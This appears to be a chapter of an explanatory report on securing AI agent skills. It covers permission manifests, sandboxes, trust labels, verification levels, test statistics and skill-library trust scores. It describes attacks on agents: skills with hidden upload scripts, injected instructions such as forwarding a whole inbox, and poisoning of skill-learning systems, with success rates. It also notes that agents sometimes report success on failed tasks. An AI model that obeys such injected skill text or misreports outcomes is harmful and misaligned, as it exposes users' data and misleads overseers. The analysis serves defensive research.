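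SkillGuard checks each tool call before the agent carries it out. It translates the call into permissions and compares them with the manifest, the workspace's default rules and the user's earlier approvals. Since a shell command can do almost anything, a separate model reads the command and any workspace script it starts, and predicts which permissions they need. In one example, a Word-editing skill contained a disguised upload script much like the one in the presentation skill. SkillGuard blocked it because the manifest didn't include permission to post data.

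For scripts, SkillGuard gives a weaker bound than a sandbox, because it depends on the model's prediction of what the script will do. The published design does not confine the process after SkillGuard lets it start, so a script that the model misread could take actions its manifest does not permit. The researchers ran their tests in containers, but for reproducibility rather than to enforce the manifests. A harness could combine the two approaches by having an operating-system sandbox enforce the same manifest.

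Pan and colleagues tested SkillGuard on SkillInject, a benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing a harmful instruction. The instruction either blends into the skill's normal steps or stands out. For each agent, they ran 50 attacks of each type.

| Agent | Model | Blended attacks that succeeded: without, with SkillGuard | Obvious attacks that succeeded: without, with SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
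| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78%, 54% | 56%, 36% |
| Codex CLI | GPT-5.4-mini | 24%, 6% | 48%, 14% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4%, 2% | 6%, 4% |
| All three | | 35.3%, 20.7% | 36.7%, 18.0% |

Two of the researchers wrote the manifests by hand from the safe versions, so no attacker influenced them. Even with these favourable manifests, SkillGuard reduced the number of successful blended attacks by less than half. The manifests had 171 entries in total, an average of 7.4 per skill. This implies about 23 distinct skills, so many of the 50 tests probably shared a skill with another test.

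Most of the attacks that got through used permissions the skill needed for its normal work. In one, the attacker told an email skill to forward the whole inbox to an outside address, which takes the same permissions as sending a message. In another, the attacker made a document skill replace politically sensitive words. Pan and colleagues recommend limiting network permissions to named hosts. This would help against uploads to a stranger's server, but probably not against the forwarded email, which goes through the same mail service as legitimate messages.

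The tests automatically approved every declared permission that required the user's consent. Pan and colleagues argue that real users would have stopped some of the attacks. That may be true, but Pandey and colleagues cite evidence that people get used to repeated permission warnings. An extra prompt for each invoice could therefore soon become routine.

With SkillGuard, agents completed 100 of 124 legitimate tasks, down from 108, and all eight losses occurred in Codex CLI. They used 24.7% more tokens on average. Run times nearly doubled in Codex CLI, which tended to replan after each refusal, but fell by 43% in Claude Code, which tended to stop.

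### Permissions for the current task

A manifest gives a skill the same permissions on every call, but different tasks need different ones. If a colleague asks only for a draft invoice, the skill has no reason to contact the billing service. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, call an action a over-privileged for a request p if

¬Auth(a, p) ∨ Unnec(a, p),

meaning that the request doesn't authorise the action or that the task succeeds without it. In one marketplace skill for tracking work sessions, a request for a seven-day graph also led the agent to send the report to a Telegram account and collect the computer's network settings and command history.

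Their tool maps the actions in a skill's instructions and scripts, then generates tasks that should trigger the suspicious ones. It runs each task twice, with and without the action. A model judges whether the request authorised the action and whether the task was still completed without it. On 200 skills that the researchers had labelled by hand, the tool found 95 of the 100 over-privileged ones and wrongly flagged six of the other 100. It also confirmed over-privileged behaviour in 6,590 of 68,312 marketplace skills.

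To restrict an over-privileged action, SkillScope adds a condition to SKILL.md, such as sending the report only when the user asks for it, and splits scripts so that the agent can run only the relevant part. It doesn't delete the action, because another task may need it. The researchers tested these changes on the 95 over-privileged skills in four widely used agents. Of the 279 over-privileged actions in the original skills, 34 remained in Claude Code, 29 in Codex, 38 in Cursor and 27 in Trae. In a separate comparison, all 249 legitimate tasks still worked with the added conditions, but only 144 did when the researchers removed the actions.

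The reductions may be somewhat overstated. The figure of 279 comes from the researchers' own test environment, and they didn't run the original skills on the four agents, which might have refused some of the actions. They also seem to have tested the conditions on the same requests they used to write them.

The larger problem for a trust label is that the harness doesn't enforce the condition, so the model has to interpret it. Wu and colleagues report that some agents missed a condition among the surrounding text. If a stranger influenced the skill, that text may also undermine the condition. A sandbox enforces its limits whatever the text says, but those limits are set on the machine, whereas a condition in SKILL.md is copied with the skill.

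A harness could enforce limits for each task by adding a third set to the calculation:

G = M ∩ P ∩ R,

where R contains the permissions that the user's request justifies. For a draft invoice, R would include the PDF but no network access. A model would have to derive R and could make mistakes, but if it did so before reading any skill, text from the documentation page couldn't influence the result.

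### What a permitted skill can still do

Two faults from the earlier comparison of typed and labelled scripts, the stranger's account number and the duplicate invoice, would also get through the sandbox because both use only the permitted host and key. A hostile script might also upload the PDF to another customer's account at the same billing service, which a filter that checks only the host would allow. The proxy could prevent this by adding the company's key itself and rejecting any other credentials. The script's verification level, a separate grade for the evidence that a skill behaves as declared, covers whether the invoice is correct.

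Separate sandboxes don't prevent harm from combining skills that each stay within their permissions. Suppose one skill can read contracts but has no network access, while another can message a supplier but can't open company files. If the agent copies text from the first to the second, the second can send a contract outside the company without either skill exceeding its permissions. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) identifies file access combined with outgoing network access as the dominant pattern among potentially harmful combinations. It suggests asking the user before data passes from a file-reading skill to an unrelated skill with network access.

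It also describes a way to enforce this without a prompt each time. The harness attaches a set of permitted operations, B, to each value. When a value v passes through skills s₁ to sₙ, the result gets

B(result) = B(v) ∩ B(s₁) ∩ … ∩ B(sₙ).

If the contract's label doesn't allow sending data to the supplier, no later skill can send it there, whatever that skill's own manifest allows. The harness has to keep this label when the contract's text enters the agent's context, because the model may paraphrase the text before passing it on.

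The text that a skill returns also needs trust and secrecy labels. Under the rules for static analysis, if the harness hasn't analysed a script, the output takes the lowest trust level and the highest secrecy level among the script and everything it could read. The invoice number returned by the invoice skill therefore gets a trust level of 0. Its secrecy level is 2, the same as a credential's, because the script held the API key. Static analysis can correct the secrecy level by showing that the script returns only one field of the server's reply. Keeping the key in the proxy would also reduce the secrecy level to 1, the level of the PDF.

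The format check limits the damage from a hostile result. Twelve digits can carry at most about 40 bits (12 × log₂ 10), too few for a written instruction or a typical API key. The number can still be wrong, and several calls could leak more than a single call can, so the check doesn't justify removing the labels.

Error messages are harder to restrict because they usually contain free text. If the billing service's reply includes an instruction and the script passes it on, the agent may use another, more powerful skill to carry it out. Jiang and colleagues note that outside text can cause this kind of misuse even when the skill is intact, so checks on the skill don't catch it. They recommend tracking data flows and separating inputs from outputs. The harness could replace each error with a code from a fixed list and store the full message where the agent can't read it. If the agent needs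 to read the message to repair the script, the agent's context falls to level 0, and so does the repaired script.

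## What passing a test can change

A sandbox can keep the invoice script away from other files and hosts, but it can't show that the invoices are correct. To check that, the agent sends an invoice through a test account and looks at the reply. If the reply indicates success, most people would trust the script a little more. Under Biba's rule, however, a passed test can't raise the skill's trust label by itself. The company has to endorse the skill, which means deciding exactly what it is endorsing.

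| Claim about the invoice skill | What one passed test adds | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| It works | One invoice produced a success reply | Many different invoices, checked against the company's own records |
| It stays within its declared effects | Nothing, unless the harness recorded the script's effects | A sandbox, or static analysis of the script and its package |
| It has no hidden harmful behaviour | Almost nothing, since the behaviour may depend on a condition the test didn't meet | An analysis of every branch, or limits that make the behaviour harmless |

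NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* treats similar questions separately for packaged skills. A scanner looks for risky behaviour and can reject a skill outright. Agents then attempt a set of tasks in a sandbox, with and without the skill, and the difference in their scores counts as the skill's contribution. A signature over the skill's folder lets users confirm they received the version the reviewers approved. Each step produces its own report, and a good result in one doesn't make up for a bad result in another, so a skill that scores well on security still isn't ready for release if it doesn't improve the agents' work.

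### Metere's verification levels

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) proposes four verification levels and ties each to the number of approvals a person has to give. Metere starts from the premise that a signature identifies who signed a skill but doesn't establish how it behaves. Without better evidence, the harness would have to ask a person before every irreversible action, and busy people would soon approve everything.

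An action is irreversible if the harness can't undo it on its own, as with sending an email or an invoice. Changes the harness can undo, such as a file edit it holds in a buffer, need no approval at any level.

| Level | Evidence | When a person may have to approve an irreversible action |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | None | Every time, even if the manifest lists the action |
| Declared | An authorised signer has examined the skill and attests that its effects stay within the manifest | Only if the manifest doesn't list the action |
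| Tested | The same, plus a test run in which the skill's effects matched the log | As for declared, but the harness also compares effects with the log and stops the session if they differ |
| Formal | A proof, which a machine can check, that the skill stays within its manifest | As for tested |

Metere is inconsistent about actions missing from the manifest. Under the rules for the levels, they may be sent to a person, but elsewhere in the paper, the harness refuses them outright.

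Human approvals disappear at the declared level, when a signer vouches for the skill. Passing the test removes no further approvals but adds a check while the skill runs. For the invoice skill, someone at the company would have to examine the script and sign its manifest, after which the harness would stop asking about each request to the billing service. Reviewing skills this way is manageable for a dozen but much less so for an agent that writes a dozen a day. Metere allows the company to delegate grading to an automated pipeline, but the company then has to trust the pipeline's tests.

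The agent can't raise a skill's level. The harness reads the levels at startup, before it reads any outside text, and never raises one during a session. It also freezes the skills it has loaded. If the agent wants to edit one, a person has to approve the change, and the edited version is a new skill that must be verified again. An invoice script written on Monday morning couldn't be used until the next restart, and would still start as unverified unless a signer had graded it. Metere prefers fixed levels to a continuous score because an agent might argue a score up in small steps.

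### Matching effects to approvals

To reach the tested level, a skill has to satisfy a criterion that links the harness's log to the outside world. Let D be the changes that an observer finds in a chosen set of objects after a run, and let S be the irreversible actions that the log records as approved and completed. The check reduces every entry to an operation and a target, such as "delete" and "report.txt". The run passes if

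D = S,

counting repeats. If the log contains one approved deletion but two files have gone, the run fails. It also fails if the log contains an approved deletion and the file is still there, or if a different file has gone.

For the invoice skill, D is hard to observe because sending an invoice changes records on an outside server. If the company watches only its own files, D is empty and even a correct run fails. The company could leave network requests out of both D and S, but then a request to a stranger's host would also go unnoticed. It would do better to check its own account at the billing service, using a login that didn't come from the documentation page. If the script posts to the wrong host, the log will show a completed request, but the invoice will be missing from the account.

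The criterion still misses the two faults that got through the sandbox. As Metere acknowledges, it doesn't check the content of a change, so an invoice with a stranger's account number passes. Two copies of an invoice also pass if the harness approved both, because D and S then each contain two entries. The criterion can't detect a script that reads a file and leaks it through a channel that neither the log nor the observer covers. The definition also needs a repair because S contains only irreversible actions while D contains every change, so a permitted edit to a watched file would look like a breach once saved.

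In one of the two experiments Metere reports, a program ran groups of two to eight agents on collections of 10 to 200 files. The agents' roles inclined them to delete or alter files. Of the 27,000 runs, 5,400 were clean and the rest contained a planted fault of a kind the criterion covers. The check flagged every fault and no clean run. Each planted fault makes D and S differ by definition, so the result mainly confirms that the software compares the two lists correctly.

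For the other experiment, language models from ten families wrote 9,724 messages and requests, about half of them adversarial. An open-source harness that combined the criterion with a scanner for sensitive data blocked 76.3% of the adversarial ones and no legitimate ones. With a behaviour monitor added, it blocked 80.2% of the adversarial ones and 0.6% of the legitimate ones. Metere attributes the misses to models that failed to write a recognisable attack, and reports that the harness detected every recognisable one. This explanation is hard to assess because an attack seems to count as recognisable only if it has a form that the harness is built to detect.

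Neither experiment, as published, assigns a skill a level and then tracks its behaviour. Neither measures how many prompts people saw or whether they read them more carefully. The levels are therefore a design proposal with a working implementation from Enclawed, the company where Metere works.

### Who controls the decision to trust

The criterion does not specify who writes the test, which matters a lot if the agent writes it from the same page as the script. Research on programming languages addresses a closely related problem. Programs that protect secrets sometimes have to deliberately release part of one, as when a login page reveals that a password was wrong. In *Robust Declassification*, Zdancewic and Myers (2001) introduced a condition for doing this safely. An attacker who interferes with the program should learn no more than one who only watches it, so the attacker must not control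 what the program releases or whether it releases anything.

Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic (2006), in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, applied a similar restriction to endorsement. One of their examples contains a line much like this:

```
if x then y := endorse(z)
```

The attacker controls x, and the program later uses y to decide whether to release a secret. The type system rejects the program because the attacker decides whether the endorsement happens, even though a programmer wrote it deliberately. Robust endorsement requires that an untrusted source not control the decision to trust it.

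A test makes endorsement conditional on a result. Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Attacker Control and Impact for Confidentiality and Integrity*, call this a checked endorsement. A website uses one when it accepts a new password only from a user who can supply the old one. For the invoice skill, it might look like this:

```
endorse(skill) if reply == expected_reply
  then run without approval
  else ask a person
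```

The skill may be untrusted, since the check is there to decide whether to accept it, but everything else in the condition must already be trusted. Askarov and Myers describe a program that endorses a value u if it equals u′, where the attacker controls both. The type system rejects this program because the attacker can make the two values match. An agent's check has the same flaw if the agent takes both the request code and `expected_reply` from the documentation page.

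Askarov and Myers use only two levels of trust. With the company's three levels, the natural extension is that a test can raise a skill no higher than the least trusted thing the test depends on, apart from the skill itself. If the test uses the inputs e₁ to eₙ,

new level ≤ min(T(e₁), …, T(eₙ)).

The server's reply is one of these inputs, so the test result, like the reply, has trust 0 until someone confirms the host. A stranger's server can return the right text even if the company writes `expected_reply` itself.

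| Part of the test | Taken from the documentation page | Independent of the page |
|---|---|---|
| The correct host | The address in the page's example | The address in the signed contract |
| The correct invoice fields | The page's sample request | An invoice that the bookkeeper sent by hand |
| Evidence of success | A reply that resembles the page's sample | The invoice appears in the company's account |
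| The verdict | The agent reads the output and decides | The harness compares the records |

Tests written from the page can still reveal mistakes, such as a misspelt field, a missing package or an example that no longer works. An agent can reasonably use them to decide whether a script is worth keeping, much as Voyager uses its self-check. But passing them can't justify giving the script more authority. Having another instance of the model write the tests doesn't help if it reads the same page, although it could write useful ones from the contract and the company's records.

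The answers to an independent test also have to be protected from the script being tested. *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (Cecchetti, Myers and Arden, 2017) describes a faulty password checker that accepts a guess without restricting what the guess may depend on. Other code in the program could submit the stored password as the guess, letting in an attacker who didn't know it. The paper's remedy, transparent endorsement, allows a program to endorse a value only if the value's source could have read all the information in it. In a skill test, the expected results correspond to the password. If the script can open the file that contains them, it can return the right answers without performing the task, so the harness should keep that file outside the script's sandbox.

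The mathematics behind these conditions isn't settled. *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real--Ideal Paradigm* (2026) argues that one of the standard formalisms doesn't extend well to programming languages. That criticism affects the proofs more than the practical advice about where a test's answers should come from.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the company builds its tests from independent sources and the script passes all 300. If each run fails independently with probability p, the probability of 300 successes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

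(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The company can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. For other numbers of clean runs, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs.

This is useful for ordinary faults, such as a script that fails on invoices with long client names. It is much less useful for rare behaviour. If something harmful happens once in 10,000 runs, the probability that 300 runs all miss it is

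(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.97.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 300 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97% | 29,956 |

Over 10,000 live invoices, the same rare behaviour would have a 63% chance of occurring at least once.

Real tests usually provide less evidence than these figures imply. Sending the same PDF 300 times is closer to one test than to 300, because a script tends to do the same thing with the same input. If the agent repairs the script after each failure, the only runs that count are those after the last edit, and new test cases are better evidence than the ones that guided the repairs. The calculation also covers only failures that the test can detect. A test that looks for a success message would count 300 invoices sent to the wrong host as successes.

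Above all, the calculation assumes that test runs resemble live runs. An attacker who influenced the script would have a strong reason to make them differ. Harmful behaviour that depends on the live account will never occur in a test account, however many tests the company runs, and may occur on the first live run.

Reading the program can reveal hidden conditions that more runs don't trigger, because each condition has to exist somewhere in the code, usually as a branch. An analyser can list the branches of a short script. The invoice script's own lines contain no branches, so a few varied runs cover them fairly well. The billing package might contain thousands, which is another reason for the company to have the agent write the script without it.

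### Code that works and is still insecure

The invoice script could send every test invoice correctly and still write the API key to a log, as the page advises. Several benchmarks measure how often coding agents produce programs that work but have security flaws. BaxBench contains 392 tasks that ask for complete backend applications, the server-side parts of websites or apps. According to *MACGen* (2026), which used the benchmark, testers run each application in an isolated environment and attack it with exploits written by experts. SusVibes takes 186 Python tasks from changes that fixed vulnerabilities in real projects and has separate tests for function and security.

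Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, built a broader test in seven languages. (They are not the Wu and colleagues who built SkillScope.) They took 150 real vulnerabilities and removed the affected code from each project. They asked agents to rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, which made 450 tasks. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests checked that the program worked and replayed an attack against it.

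The six agents produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5 did best at producing code that was both working and secure, succeeding on 25.1% of the tasks, while the others ranged from 16.4% to 24.7%. At most about a third of any agent's working solutions were therefore secure.

The researchers kept a set of functional tests only if both the original, vulnerable code and the repaired code passed it. For every vulnerability in the benchmark, code can therefore pass all the functional tests and still be open to a known, working attack.

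Everyday scripts would probably have better rates than these, because the researchers chose the hardest public vulnerabilities in each language and every task involved code that had already had a flaw. Other recent results vary widely.

| Test | Tasks | Code works | Code works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last Secure Code Benchmark, six agents | 450 | 73.6–91.3% | 16.4–25.1% |
| SecureVibeBench, best of the agent and model pairs | 105 | Not cited | 23.8% |
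| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | 48 | 94.2% | 86.7% |

The SecureVibeBench result comes from a survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). The benchmark uses C and C++ tasks based on vulnerabilities in 41 open-source projects. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports the much better result in the last row. Differences in the tasks may account for much of the gap.

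That last study also comes closest to an agent testing its own skill, because the researchers prompted Claude Code to verify that its code compiled and behaved as specified. They ran five separate sessions per task, and on six of the 48 tasks the code was insecure in all five. If each session had produced insecure code independently at the average rate of 12.9%, this would have happened on a given task only about four times in 100,000. The agent was evidently repeating the same mistakes, so a company can't assume that a few more attempts will expose them. Asking for secure code as well raised the share of secure solutions from 87.1% to 91.2%, but the share of working ones fell from 94.2% to 88.8%.

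Wu and colleagues likewise found that letting an agent take more steps didn't make its code more secure. Agents almost never secured code when the weakness depended on a policy that nobody had stated. The rule that invoices may go only to hosts in signed contracts is such a policy, and the writer of the documentation page has no reason to mention it.

These benchmarks measure accidental flaws, but an outsider could exploit the same tendency by publishing an insecure example and waiting for agents to copy it. The resulting flaw would be hard to distinguish from an accidental one. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) examines how the security of existing code affects the code agents write. It describes models' growing capability on security benchmarks as "orthogonal" to the security of the code they generate, which suggests that a company shouldn't expect better models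 to solve the problem.

Security tests can find some of these flaws if they check what the code does. For the invoice skill, the company could supply a fake API key during testing, then search the script's files, logs and network traffic for it. The script would fail this test because its debug log contains the key. Tests that only examine the code's text are weaker. Wu and colleagues rewrote the tests that came with the public vulnerabilities they used because a solution could sometimes pass by including particular comments. Even a good security test covers only the attacks its writers thought of.

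### Trust tied to what the test covered

A company that ignored test results altogether would treat a script that had failed every run like one that had passed 300. It makes more sense to count the result but limit what it applies to. The record for the invoice skill might contain the following:

```json
{
  "skill_hash": "fingerprint of the script and manifest",
  "package": "billing_client, exact version and fingerprint",
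  "environment": "billing service test account, behind the proxy",
  "capabilities": ["read the named PDF", "use the billing key",
                   "contact api.billing.example"],
  "answers_from": ["signed contract", "company account records"],
  "runs": 300,
  "failures": 0,
  "approved_by": "bookkeeper"
}
```

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if anyone edits the file. Metere ties the tested level to the skill's fingerprint, so any edit to the skill cancels the level. NVIDIA's signature does much the same for a skill's folder. But the invoice script also depends on a package that may be outside the folder, so the record needs the package's fingerprint too.

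The list of capabilities matters because the result covers only what the script could do during the test. Let C be the capabilities in the record and G the ones the script would have on a new call. The harness can skip the approval for an invoice if the fingerprints and environment match and

G ⊆ C.

If someone later adds a second host to the script's permissions, G is no longer within C, and the harness should treat the skill as untested. Moving from the test account to the live one also changes the environment. A person could approve the first few live invoices and add them to the record, though evidence from live use has its own problems.

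The skill's origin label stays at 0 after the skill passes the test. Passing the test endorses only one use of one version of the skill, and text from the documentation page remains untrusted if the agent copies it into another script.

Even this narrow endorsement depends on the sandbox, because the sandbox limits the damage on runs that the tests didn't predict. Let L be the most that one failed run can cost within the permissions G. For accidental faults, under conditions like those in the tests, the expected loss per run is at most

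p × L.

Suppose a typical invoice is for $2,000 and the worst permitted failure is that the client pays it into the wrong account. With p at 1%, the company can't rule out an average loss of $20 per invoice, which is probably too much. It could reduce that to about $2 with 3,000 clean runs. Or it could have the harness compare the account number in every invoice with the company's records, which would block that failure altogether at far less cost.

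If an attacker may have influenced the script, the company should leave p out of the calculation, because the attacker may have made the script misbehave only under conditions the tests didn't cover. The company should instead consider whether it could afford to lose L on every run until someone noticed. It may well be able to if the script can access only one PDF and one host, and the account number is checked. If the script could read every file the company has, 300 clean runs would not be enough to justify removing the approval.

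## What repeated use can change

Suppose the bookkeeper approves the first few live invoices and the script then sends 73 more without a complaint. The company has good reason to prefer this script to an unused one. It is less clear whether the company should also let it send larger invoices, or send them without approval.

A skill's reliability is how often it does its job, and its authority is what the harness allows it to do, including what it can do without approval. A success rate is direct evidence of reliability, but it doesn't show how much damage a failed run could do.

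### How Zep scores a skill

Zep Agent Skills, the service that Chalef and colleagues built to compile skills from agents' runs, has detailed rules for counting use. It stores each attempt at a task as a trace, with the objective, the events in order and the reported outcome. Agents sometimes report success on failed tasks, so Zep separately records who checked the outcome.

A check can be missing, self-reported or independent. Zep sets this verification strength based on who submits the check and ignores any strength they claim. An agent can submit only self-reported checks. A tool or an outside system, such as a test suite, can submit independent ones once the company has registered it as a verifier. A person needs permission to verify outcomes. If two checks of a trace conflict, Zep doesn't automatically admit skills based on that trace.

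Chalef and colleagues acknowledge that these rules authenticate where a result came from without proving that it is true. If the company registered the invoice script's own network tool as a verifier, a success reply from a stranger's server would count as independent evidence. A program that checks the company's billing account for the invoice would be a better verifier.

Only independently verified successes can support a new skill. One language model drafts the skill and cites the events behind each claim, and another checks whether those events support the claim. Scanners look for private data and for instructions that came from tool output. By default, a skill that passes these checks becomes available to the agent without human review, but the company can require approval for every skill or only for skills that use certain tools.

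Zep then gives the skill one of three tiers.

| Tier | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Provisional | One verified attempt supports the skill |
| Corroborated | Two or more separate attempts support it |
| Established | Its trust value reaches a threshold set in advance |

A failed attempt and its successful retry count as one attempt. The trust value depends on later use, and a use counts as a trial only if an independent verifier has confirmed its success or failure. The trust value is the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range of plausible values for an unknown success rate. For t trials, with p as the share that succeeded and z = 1.96,

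trust = [p + z²/2t − z√(p(1 − p)/t + z²/4t²)] / (1 + z²/t).

If every trial succeeded, p is 1 and the formula reduces to

trust = t / (t + z²) ≈ t / (t + 3.84).

| Trials | Successes | Trust value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 49 | 0.90 |
| 73 | 73 | 0.95 |

If the company set the threshold at 0.95, the invoice skill would need 73 clean trials to become established. A single failure would raise the requirement to 110 trials.

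Zep ranks search results with a different number, the search weight:

w = (k × n/(n + 1) + s) / (k + t).

Here n is the number of attempts that supported the skill when Zep compiled it, s is the number of successful trials, and k sets how many trials the original evidence is worth. With k at 10, a skill based on one attempt starts with a weight of 0.5. Ten successes would raise it to 0.75, while five failures would lower it to 0.33. Search multiplies the weight by a score for how well the skill's description matches the task. Before ranking, it removes skills that the agent isn't allowed to read or that don't fit the task, regardless of their weight.

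Neither number gives a skill any permissions. Zep doesn't execute skills, even to test them, because it would need a sandbox and credentials for every customer's applications. A company can run its own evaluations and have Zep require skills to pass them. But the harness that runs the invoice script must still determine what extra permissions, if any, an established skill gets over a provisional one.

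Zep's published benchmarks measure whether skills help agents complete tasks, and none includes an attacker, so they don't help with this decision. The design has controls against false outcomes and hostile instructions, but the experiments don't test them.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The Wilson formula treats trials as independent. Suppose that 70 trials consist of ten invoices to each of seven clients. Invoices to the same client share a template, a currency and a tax rule, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians often adjust for this with an effective number of trials,

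t_eff = t / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of trials per client and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ is 0.5, the 70 trials are worth about 13, and the trust value falls from 0.95 to 0.77. The company can't estimate ρ from a perfect record, because without any failures there is no way to see whether failures cluster.

A verifier can also confirm the result while missing a side effect. Suppose the stranger's server forwards every invoice to the real billing service. The invoices then appear in the company's account, so even the account check passes. After 73 trials, the skill is established, and the stranger has the API key and 73 PDFs. A sandbox that allowed connections only to the correct host would have prevented this on the first run.

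*When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026), which studies how to choose among agents by their records, assumes that the environment checks each outcome, so it treats every observation as trustworthy and only the number of observations as limited. That is reasonable for judging whether a program passed its tests, but the forwarded invoices would pass too. The paper also proposes keeping a separate score for each kind of task an agent performs. This would suit skills too, since 73 domestic invoices are weak evidence of how a skill will handle its first foreign one.

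Zep's own results include a failure of this kind. In one AppWorld scenario, some tasks asked for songs that were "liked and downloaded" and others for songs that were "liked or downloaded". The compiler merged the procedures and kept only one rule. Two of the nine combinations of model and reasoning effort then did worse on the scenario with skills than without them.

A record of past runs is even weaker evidence for a packaged skill, because a model has to interpret the skill's instructions. *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (2026) gives the example of a skill that removes unused files. The files it deletes depend on how the agent decides that a file is unused, so on some runs it may delete files the user still needs.

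Even a script, which applies the same rule every time, can work on one task and be dangerous on the next. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, without an attacker in the learning phase. They wrote 25 pairs of tasks, each pair aimed at a different type of security flaw. The first task was ordinary, such as extracting an archive into a folder, and gave the agent a reason to create and save a tool. The second was similar but sensitive, such as extracting an archive that might contain a path leading outside the folder.

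Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases, ranging from 56% to 76%. (The figure of "over 76%" in the paper's introduction doesn't match its table.) The saved tool itself was vulnerable in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, for example by skipping a necessary check. A language model judged the results, each tested model had only 25 cases, and newer models may do better. Still, successfully extracting ordinary archives would not reveal the flaw, however many times the tool was used.

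Shao and colleagues recommend scanning a new tool before saving it and having a model check it again when the agent reuses it in a new context. They didn't test this combination for saved tools. The second check would address the 31% of cases where a safe tool was used unsafely. A trust label attached only to the tool would miss these cases.

### Poisoned skills built from real successes

An attacker can also influence which successes a system learns from. In *SkillPoison*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) studied an attack in which every record describes a task that the agent completed correctly. The attack relies on behaviour that is right in some situations and wrong in others.

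Suppose clients with standing orders don't need a purchase order for each invoice. An agent that skips the purchase-order check for these clients acts correctly, and a verifier would confirm each invoice. If the system learns mainly from records of these invoices, it might write a skill that omits the standing-order condition and skips the check for every client, even though all the records are accurate.

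In the study, the attacker could choose up to 15 verified successes and attach notes that credited the target behaviour with the result. The attacker couldn't alter the runs, their outputs, the verification results or the finished skill. Zhang and colleagues tested two systems that write skills from experience, AutoSkill and Trace2Skill, on two language benchmarks and one data-analysis coding benchmark. The success rate in the table counts the specific errors the attack was meant to cause.

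| System | Tasks | Accuracy without the attack | Accuracy with it | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSkill | Whether one sentence implies another | 94.0% | 24.0% | 73.7% |
| AutoSkill | Whether two sentences mean the same | 80.0% | 57.6% | 17.9% |
| AutoSkill | Data-analysis code | 53.6% | 44.1% | 30.6% |
| Trace2Skill | Whether one sentence implies another | 92.0% | 13.0% | 71.1% |
| Trace2Skill | Whether two sentences mean the same | 78.6% | 3.8% | 95.7% |
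| Trace2Skill | Data-analysis code | 53.6% | 36.0% | 36.6% |

The paper's abstract gives only the 95.7% figure. More records generally made the attack stronger. On Trace2Skill, success rates ranged from 14% to 34% with five records and from 14% to 74% with ten.

These rates probably overstate the danger to a busy company, because the attacker's 15 records seem to have been the only ones the system learned from, whereas a company's library would draw on many other runs. Removing the notes returned AutoSkill's accuracy on the first set of tasks to 96%, so the genuine successes alone did no visible harm there, but it made almost no difference on the code tasks. The tests measured wrong answers, and none involved stolen credentials or damaged files.

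Despite these limits, the study exposes a gap in any rule that promotes a skill for verified success. The gap would remain even if Zep's independent verifiers were all honest and right about these records. Zep would also reduce the risk in other ways, by checking each claim against the events of the run and keeping separate fields for when to use a skill and when not to. Nobody has published a test of whether those fields would preserve a condition that was never explicit in the successful runs.

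### Recurrence as false confirmation

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a related attack that depends on repetition in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who built SkillsMetric.) Their main target was SkillClaw, which collects sessions from many users and has a model decide whether to refine a shared skill, create a new one or do nothing. The attacker is an ordinary user who can read the skills and contribute sessions, but can't see other users' sessions or edit the library.

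Each trial used an existing skill for editing spreadsheets and a batch of 30 records, three of them from the attacker. The attacker's records made a harmful step look as if it had helped the task succeed. The four kinds of harmful step were sending out sensitive data, deleting source files, changing where packages come from and turning off security checks. The researchers used harmless stand-ins for all four.

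The harmful step ended up in the skill in 546 of 600 trials (91%). The rate ranged from 70% with GPT-5.4 to 100% with two other models. On Trace2Skill, the step ended up in the skill in 369 of 600 trials (61.5%). In that attack, the attacker supplied failed runs and made it look as if they had failed because the step was missing. Zep doesn't let failed attempts support a step in a procedure, so this version of the attack should not work against it.

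In a separate test on SkillClaw, Chen and colleagues varied the number of attacker's records.

| Attacker's records | Batch size | Trials in which the step entered the skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 of 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | 30 | 25 of 25 |
| 3 | 100 | 22 of 25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 of 5 |

The largest jump came between one record and two. Two separate attempts are also enough for a Zep skill to count as corroborated, and the published definition doesn't require them to come from different users. Counting attempts is a poor substitute for counting independent sources, although the SkillClaw results don't apply directly to Zep, which has checks that SkillClaw lacked in these tests.

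No agent ran the poisoned skills, so the rates describe only what SkillClaw and Trace2Skill wrote. The researchers had also switched off SkillClaw's optional checks on session quality and finished skills. In a preliminary experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the attack produced the complete target behaviour in none of 18 cases, and Trace2Skill rejected all nine of its cases. In their main experiment, the attack succeeded up to 93.6% of the time. The results evidently depend heavily on the target behaviour and the set-up.

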